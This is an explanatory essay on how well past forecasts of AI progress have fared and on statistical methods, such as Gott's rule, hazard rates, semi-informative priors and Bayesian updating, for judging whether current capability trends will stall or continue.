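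The median date researchers gave for human-level AI was 2056 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved up to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Their date for full automation of labour also became much earlier that year. Neither date has arrived, so the shifts don't show which survey was more accurate, but they do suggest that researchers had not expected progress like that of 2022 and 2023.

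Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When a 2016 survey asked researchers for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, their answer was 40 years away. When it asked for the probability of human-level AI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. According to Sarma and colleagues, its users once expected AGI in about 50 years, but by 2025 they expected it in about five, which implies a date near 2030. By early 2026 the median forecast was about 2033. Metaculus has several AGI questions with different criteria, so part of the difference may come from comparing different questions.

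### Tournaments and expert panels

Tournaments provide better evidence because the organisers fix the questions beforehand and record everyone's probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI later achieved:

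| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The four errors are related, since anyone who underestimated language models would probably have made all of them. Across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

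Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the combined forecasts did not clearly beat that rule. Extending a trend can still fail badly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the best scores of OpenAI's GPT models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% in December 2024.

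Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a smaller contest. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by mid-2022, and it scored 50%. In his next contest, for 2023, forecasters' predictions were again too low, and AI experts' were even lower. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecasts were higher than the forecasters', so it is unclear which group is more reliable on benchmarks.

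More recent forecasts have sometimes been too low as well. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

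A reader pointed out that 33% meant only five problems out of 15. A model able to solve 20% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in six by luck. The panel's forecast was still too low, but GPT-5.2 may not have been five years ahead of the pace the panel expected.

People who expect rapid progress have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

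| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

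Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion (the true figure was about $6.4 billion), but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted the next year's scores no more accurately than the rest, so a good forecast of those scores doesn't show that someone is right about when AGI will arrive.

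### The record of AI 2027

Few forecasts contain as many checkable details as *AI 2027*. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that pace, the scenario's superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028 rather than March 2027, or 35 months after publication rather than 23.

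Some predictions were close. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, the best score was 80% in August and 82% in late September. Those scores came from running a model several times and choosing the best answer. Epoch AI's stricter figure was only 80.9% at the end of the year.

The authors also concede that they overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. But one of them wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted.

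In late 2025 Gary Marcus claimed vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that even *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now agreed that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. A year later Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. AGI and a superhuman researcher are different targets, but the reversal is still striking. Though *AI 2027* looked too fast in late 2025, the forecasters now think AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario.

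In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up they inferred in November. Events with a 4% chance should happen about once in every 25 such forecasts, so one miss doesn't prove the model wrong. But the forecast covered only three months, which makes bad luck a less plausible explanation.

The forecast error may also be smaller than it looks, because METR's estimate has a wide margin of error. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that outsiders mostly cannot tell how convincing the evidence behind the estimate is.

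Zvi Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have changed their minds sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

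### Individual optimists and sceptics

A fair comparison applies the same rule to both sides. A prediction is right if the event happened by the stated date and wrong if it didn't. It stays open until the deadline unless the outcome is clear sooner.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong |
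| Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for the industry |
| Marcus, March 2024: no GPT-5 and no reliable cure for made-up answers in 2024 | Right |
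| Marcus, 2022: no AI does more than two of his five tasks by 2029 | Open |
| Marcus, 2025: no AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | Open |

The verdicts on Musk's 2024 prediction and McLau's come from *2025 in AI predictions*. McLau's shows why the probability matters as well as the outcome. He gave his prediction a 60% chance, and predictions made at 60% should be wrong four times in ten. His Brier score of 0.36 is much better than the 0.95 that superforecasters received on the Mathematical Olympiad.

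Hinton was partly right about the technology, since programs can match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. He advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. Self-driving taxis arrived, but in far smaller numbers than Musk promised. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

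Amodei's forecast was too early but not absurd. By April 2026, seven months after his later deadline, the software company that He and colleagues studied had reached about the level he predicted. Adoption was much lower elsewhere, and most GitHub projects were still not using coding agents in February 2026. Amodei seems to have expected the rest of the industry to change as fast as the companies closest to AI.

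Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), is harder to grade because he gave no date and named no test. He argued that larger networks would not by themselves produce reliable understanding. Read as a forecast of benchmark scores, his argument would have failed within months, when the best score on MATH reached 50%. His claim about reliability is still arguable, because models still make mistakes that few people would.

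Marcus's later claims are easier to test. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He also predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025. Judges will have to decide whether AI has succeeded at some of the tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

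Most of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions are also unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It leaves the other four undecided. His prediction of AGI by 2027 still has a year to run.

### Whether the errors have a pattern

Hinton's and Musk's failed forecasts suggest that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effects. Prieto (2023) tested a similar idea in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, using 69 resolved questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, though chance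 could explain that error. Across all the questions, the errors cancelled out.

Prieto doubts that his result shows much about practical effects. The questions on computing power partly concerned supercomputers that do little AI work, and the number of papers published in six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

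Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, fits the pattern better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda he forecast did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, praises Kokotajlo's record highly, but he worked with him on *AI 2027*.

Two kinds of evidence go against the pattern. Even people who expected rapid progress badly underestimated revenue, which is a real-world effect. Forecasters who expected fast progress also have not consistently underestimated benchmark scores, since the 2025 survey was about right and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

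The errors therefore depend on who is forecasting and on what has to change for the forecast to come true. Broad panels of experts and superforecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, so it is reasonable to raise their forecasts. Raising Kokotajlo's 2025 predictions in the same way would have made them less accurate. Optimists have most often been too early when success required hospitals, car makers or the public to change. Revenue can grow without much change of that kind, because a customer only needs to decide that a subscription is worth its price.

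### Which forecasts reach a verdict

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the boldest claims and the most embarrassing failures. The older databases have a similar bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection of 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Compilers with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

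Timing also biases the results. A prediction about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled before then only if it happens. Until 2030, every settled prediction by an optimist is therefore a success, and every one by a sceptic is a failure. For example, the panel's LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 proved too low within weeks, while a forecast that was too high would still be open.

The opposite bias affects Armstrong and Sotala's database. By 2012, the dates given in 15 of its predictions had passed, and all 15 had failed. Human-level AI did not yet exist, so no prediction of its arrival could have come true. A database compiled the year after human-level AI arrived would contain some successes, even if forecasters were no more skilled than before.

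Vague probabilities also make forecasts hard to check. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He gave no number, so if nothing of the kind happens by May 2027, nobody will be able to say whether he was wrong.

Accuracy on short-term questions may also be a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The next large group of questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

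## How to weigh a lasting trend against the risk of a stall

One way to judge whether AI progress will last is to find out how long comparable trends have lasted, turn that into a starting probability, and revise it as new measurements arrive. Forecasters need a method like this because they can't tell from track records whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### How well technological trends extrapolate

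The best general evidence comes from the costs of other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested simple extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. Starting from past dates, they assumed each technology's cost would keep falling at the same rate as over the previous five years. They compared 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

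They assumed that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shocks. If K is the typical size of a shock, m is the number of yearly changes used to measure the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

$$K^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in measuring the original trend, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast looks. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.5K one year ahead, 7.7K ten years ahead and 14K twenty years ahead.

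Forecast errors grew with the time horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by adding a term tuned to match the errors. Those errors include cases where some of the 53 trends changed abruptly, but such breaks were not common or large enough to make extrapolation useless. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

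"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. The paper started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because the full data showed no clear fall in cost. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. Technologies that improved faster also deviated more from their trends, and AI is among the fast ones. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest to fall in the data, halved about every ten months, while AI time horizons have doubled every four to seven months.

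Costs may also be easier to extrapolate than quantities. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its growth continued, though they warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Training compute is partly a quantity like solar production, because someone has to pay for each increase.

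### Trends that broke

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, is a well-known example of a trend that ended. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, so speed doubled about every two years and nine months. At that rate, desktop chips would have passed 500 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest reached about 6 gigahertz.

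Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s because of heat. Engineers had kept chips cool by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but very small transistors leaked so much current that the voltage could not fall much further. Chipmakers instead put more processors on each chip and ran them in parallel. AI training works well on parallel processors, so the computing power available for AI kept growing.

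Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900 km/h, which is still roughly the speed of a modern airliner. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, but few customers would pay for them. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, used a lot of fuel per passenger, and many governments banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

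Both slowdowns were hard to predict from a chart of past speeds. Processor clock speeds rose especially fast in the late 1990s, shortly before they levelled off. Measurements of heat or fuel use would have been more useful for predicting the slowdowns. The equivalents for AI are electric power, good data and the money for new chips.

Expectations can also keep a trend going. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law about transistor counts became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew that anyone who fell behind the predicted pace would lose to competitors. AI companies invest for similar reasons. This makes the trend sturdier as long as investors believe in it, but also more vulnerable to a loss of confidence.

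### Gott's rule

The simplest starting estimate uses only a trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed it in 1993. Suppose someone observes a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is n years old, it lasts at least m more years whenever that fraction is no more than n/(n + m), so

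$$P(\text{lasts } m \text{ more years})=\frac{n}{n+m}$$

METR's data begin with GPT-2 in 2019, so the growth in time horizons has lasted about seven years. The chance that it continues for two more years is 7/9, or 78%.

The answer from Gott's rule depends on the start date chosen for the trend. It is 65% counting from GPT-4's release and 88% counting from the start of the 15-year rise in training compute. The rule also doesn't account for the causes of progress, so it would give the same answer for any other seven-year-old trend.

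Gott's rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. A reader commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that people interested in when AI will arrive are not spread evenly over the history of AI. If their number doubles at a steady rate until AI arrives, half of them live through only the last doubling. Similarly, far more people ask whether AI progress will last now than in 2019, so a typical person who asks may be nearer the end of the trend than Gott's rule assumes.

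### A hazard rate from past winters

A second estimate uses the history of AI. A hazard rate is the probability per year that a trend ends, given that it has lasted until then. Two winters in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop give a rate of 2/70, or 2.9% a year. If the rate h stays constant, the chance that a trend survives t years is

$$P(\text{survives})=e^{-ht}$$

which is 94% for two years.

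Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 10% a year. Haigh's view that there was only one winter would halve the estimate to 1.4%. But a new winter cannot start during an existing one, and leaving out the winter years (1974–80 and 1987–2000) raises the estimate to 3.9%.

The larger problem is that winters are a poor proxy for stalls. Speech recognition and chess programs kept improving through both winters. Progress on a single method can also stop while AI as a whole is popular, as it did for neural networks in the 1970s. Counting each method's long interruptions separately would give a higher rate of stalls. Money may matter more now than it did in the earlier winters, since rising spending accounts for roughly two fifths of the growth in effective compute, so a future winter would be more likely to cause a stall.

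It may be better to estimate the risk from each cause and add them up. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another winter. If each had a 3% chance per year of stalling progress, the total risk would be 15% per year. The forecaster has to avoid counting the same event twice, for example when tighter credit causes a compute bottleneck.

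### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when AGI will arrive using almost no information about how AI works. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI with a constant but unknown chance of success, so each year without AGI is evidence that the chance is low.

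The method needs a first-year probability, meaning the chance a sensible person would have given to success in the first year of research. Call it 1/X. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly to learn from failure, the chance in the next year after n failed years is 1/(X + n), and the chance of success within k years is

$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ years})=\frac{k}{n+X-1+k}$$

With a first-year probability of 1 in 100 and 70 years of failure, the chance within the next ten years is 10/179, or 5.6%. The choice of X matters a great deal:

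| First-year probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 12.3% |

Davidson favoured values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, based on how often ambitious research goals and transformative technologies had succeeded. The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. He rejected it because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had an even chance of building AGI in their first year.

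Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson counted attempts in calendar years and also in compute, where each 1% increase in the largest amount of training compute is one attempt. If compute grows fourfold a year, that makes 139 attempts a year. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years and 15% with compute. Combining several versions gave him 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

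The method leaves out how capable existing systems are. As Epoch AI notes, Davidson pointed out that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems at the time were far less capable than AGI. By late 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low. With X = 100, the chance of AGI in the next year is only 1 in 170. Someone who gives even odds of AGI within that year is implicitly claiming that what has happened since is about 170 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't.

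Davidson's formula can also estimate the risk of a stall if we treat a stall as the "success". Suppose the chance of a stall was 1 in 10 in the trend's first year, and seven years have passed without one. The chance of a stall in the next two years is then 2/18, or 11%. Gott's rule gives 22% for the same period, and the record of AI winters gives 6%. These estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how fragile a new trend is, and seven years of data are too few to show which assumption is right.

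### From a 16-hour task to a year of work

The following example shows how much these starting estimates matter, but it is not a forecast. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/16), or about seven, doublings. A model would reach a time horizon of one working year in July 2028 if each doubling took four months, and in April 2030 if each took seven. The table gives the chance that no stall begins before a model reaches that horizon.

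| Risk of a stall | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 98% | 96% |
| 2.9% a year (two winters in 70 years) | 94% | 89% |
| 10% a year | 79% | 66% |
| 20% a year | 63% | 44% |
| Gott's rule | 75% | 63% |

The doubling time matters a lot when the risk of a stall is high, because slower growth leaves more years in which a stall can happen, but it hardly matters when the risk is low.

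The starting horizon is uncertain too. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a 20% annual hazard and four-month doublings, the chance of reaching 2,000 hours without a stall is 59% from the bottom of that range and 71% from the top. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was about 3.1 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 9.3 doublings, which lowers the chance to 54%, or 34% if each doubling takes seven months.

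A constant hazard is probably the least realistic assumption. OpenAI projects that its spending will grow more slowly from around 2028, and electric power could limit training at about the same time. If the hazard were 5% a year until the end of 2027 and 20% a year afterwards, the chance of avoiding a stall would be 83% with four-month doublings and 58% with seven-month ones. The chance is higher with four-month doublings because most of the progress needed would happen before the hazard rose.

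A stall would delay a one-year horizon but might not prevent it, and reaching that horizon would not by itself produce transformative AI.

### Learning from another year of data

A starting estimate should change as evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a stall has begun. A year later, the best models are still on trend. The forecaster judges that such a reading had a 10% chance if there was a stall and a 90% chance if there was not. Bayes' rule gives

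$$P(\text{stall}\mid\text{on trend})=\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.9}\approx 2.7\%$$

Under the same assumptions, a year's reading below the trend raises the probability of a stall from 20% to 69%.

The revised 2.7% covers only the chance that a stall had already begun. A new cause could start one the following year, so the forecaster still has to add the hazard for that year. A long run of good readings can justify a lower hazard, but it cannot rule out a limit ahead.

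The 10% and 90% also assume that the test would detect a stall within a year. That is reasonable for a sudden stop but not for a gradual slowdown. If a stalling trend had a 50% chance of still producing a good reading, that reading would lower the probability of a stall only from 20% to 12%.

### Benchmarks with the same fault

Benchmarks that test similar skills are not fully separate evidence. METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both rely heavily on programming and other tasks with checkable answers, and they test many of the same models. Developers who train for such tasks raise both scores. If the two measures were independent, and each had the 10% and 90% chances above, two good readings would cut the probability of a stall from 20% to 0.3%. Because they overlap, the drop should be smaller.

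Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared fault of this kind keeps both measures on trend whatever happens to AI's general ability. One on-trend result then lowers the probability of a stall from 20% to 9.0%, and a second lowers it only to 8.1%. A test with different weaknesses would be much more useful than another similar benchmark.

Cost forecasts have the same problem. Moore's law, in its general form, extrapolates costs over time, while Wright's law relates them to the total amount produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would be overconfident. Forecasters can share errors too. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories have overlapping social circles and incentives.

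Faulty benchmarks can make progress look slower or faster than it is. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Someone who relied on MMLU alone could mistake scores nearing the maximum for a stall. The test may also have overstated earlier progress, because GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it might have seen the questions in training. These faults make flat scores likely even without a stall and rising scores likely even during one. That brings the two probabilities in Bayes' rule closer together, which weakens the update.

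### Combining scenarios without averaging their dates

Most forecasters consider more than one future possible. The natural way to combine these futures is to give each a weight and a date, but averaging the dates can give a meaningless result. The weights below are again only an example, and the forecast is still for growth from 16 hours to 2,000.

| Scenario | Weight | Course of the time horizon | Reaches 2,000 hours |
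|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 25% | First doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time | December 2027 |
| Steady trend | 50% | Every doubling takes four months | July 2028 |
| Stall | 25% | Four-month doublings for a year, then 17 months each | November 2032 |

The weighted average date is June 2029, but nothing happens then in any of the three scenarios. Someone who planned for that date would be at least 11 months late in the first two scenarios and more than three years early in the third. If progress stopped completely in the stall scenario, there would be no average date.

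Averaging probabilities avoids this. For any date t, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's weight w by the probability of reaching the goal by t in that scenario, and adds the results:

$$P(\text{by } t)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{by } t)$$

In the example, the chance of reaching the goal is 25% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2028 and still 75% by the end of 2031. In a real forecast, each scenario would cover a range of dates, so the chance would rise more gradually. A planner could still see from the long flat stretch, but not from a single forecast date, that if the goal has not been reached by early 2029, it is probably several years away.

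New evidence should first change the weights on the scenarios. A year of on-trend readings would lower the weight on a stall and leave steady growth and acceleration in roughly the same proportion to each other, unless the readings were good enough to tell them apart. Evidence about how severe a stall would be should instead change the dates within the stall scenario.

Published forecasts also have to be placed in the scenario that matches their assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, assume that compute will grow more slowly and that AI cannot speed up research without more compute. Their result belongs in a slow-compute scenario, somewhere between the steady trend and a stall. Averaging it with a forecast that assumes rapid automation of research would combine assumptions that cannot both be true.

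### How current forecasts express the range

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

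People are likely to quote the panel's median date of 2050 and overlook that it assumes AGI arrives this century. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and the chance that it then arrives by 2050 is 50%, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The panel's unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The range reflects disagreement among the forecasters and is not a confidence interval. They define such AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, so a looser definition cannot explain the gap of more than 20 years between their forecast and the panel's. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered months before METR published its assessment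 of Anthropic.

Their forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 also depends on nobody deliberately slowing development much. If the chance of arrival that year were 60% without a slowdown, and there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 45%. Someone who thinks a pause is likely could accept all of their technical analysis and still expect a later date.

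The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment for governments led by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. But "plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% one, so a reader cannot tell how much to spend on preparing for each. Such reports also date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition, from January 2025, needed two updates within the year because capabilities were advancing too fast for its annual schedule.

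Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to decide which scenarios to prepare for. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. But compute and investment are inputs to AI development, and progress could stall even while companies keep spending.

### Observations that should change a forecast

An observation is useful if it is likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others. The thresholds below are rough, and meeting one for a year or more would be more convincing than meeting it briefly.

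| Area | Towards a stall | Towards acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | The best score rises by less than seven points a year, half its recent rate, and new tests also show slow gains | The best score rises by more than 25 points a year, with several developers contributing |
| Real research tasks | On a fixed set of tasks, the 50% time horizon takes over a year to double | The 80% horizon starts to grow as fast as benchmark horizons |
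| Computing power | Training runs keep growing but models improve much less than before | Progress speeds up although compute for training and experiments grows at its usual rate |
| AI research | Anthropic returns to its earlier pace while still using AI heavily | AI completes projects lasting several weeks alone, or does more than half of AI research |
| New methods | Several well-funded replacements for current methods fail | A new method brings large gains on unfamiliar tasks |

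Sarma and colleagues propose the two acceleration milestones for AI research and say that reaching either would require rethinking longer timelines. They also warn against letting any threshold trigger policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other tests that once seemed remarkable, but no single result changed policy dramatically.

Some news should have little effect on a forecast. One disappointing model is weak evidence of a stall, since GPT-4.5 disappointed people just as reasoning models were improving quickly. A fall in AI companies' share prices matters mainly if it reduces their spending on compute. A deliberate pause in training would flatten capability scores as a stall would, so a forecaster should treat the months of the pause as missing data and look at how fast models improve once training resumes.
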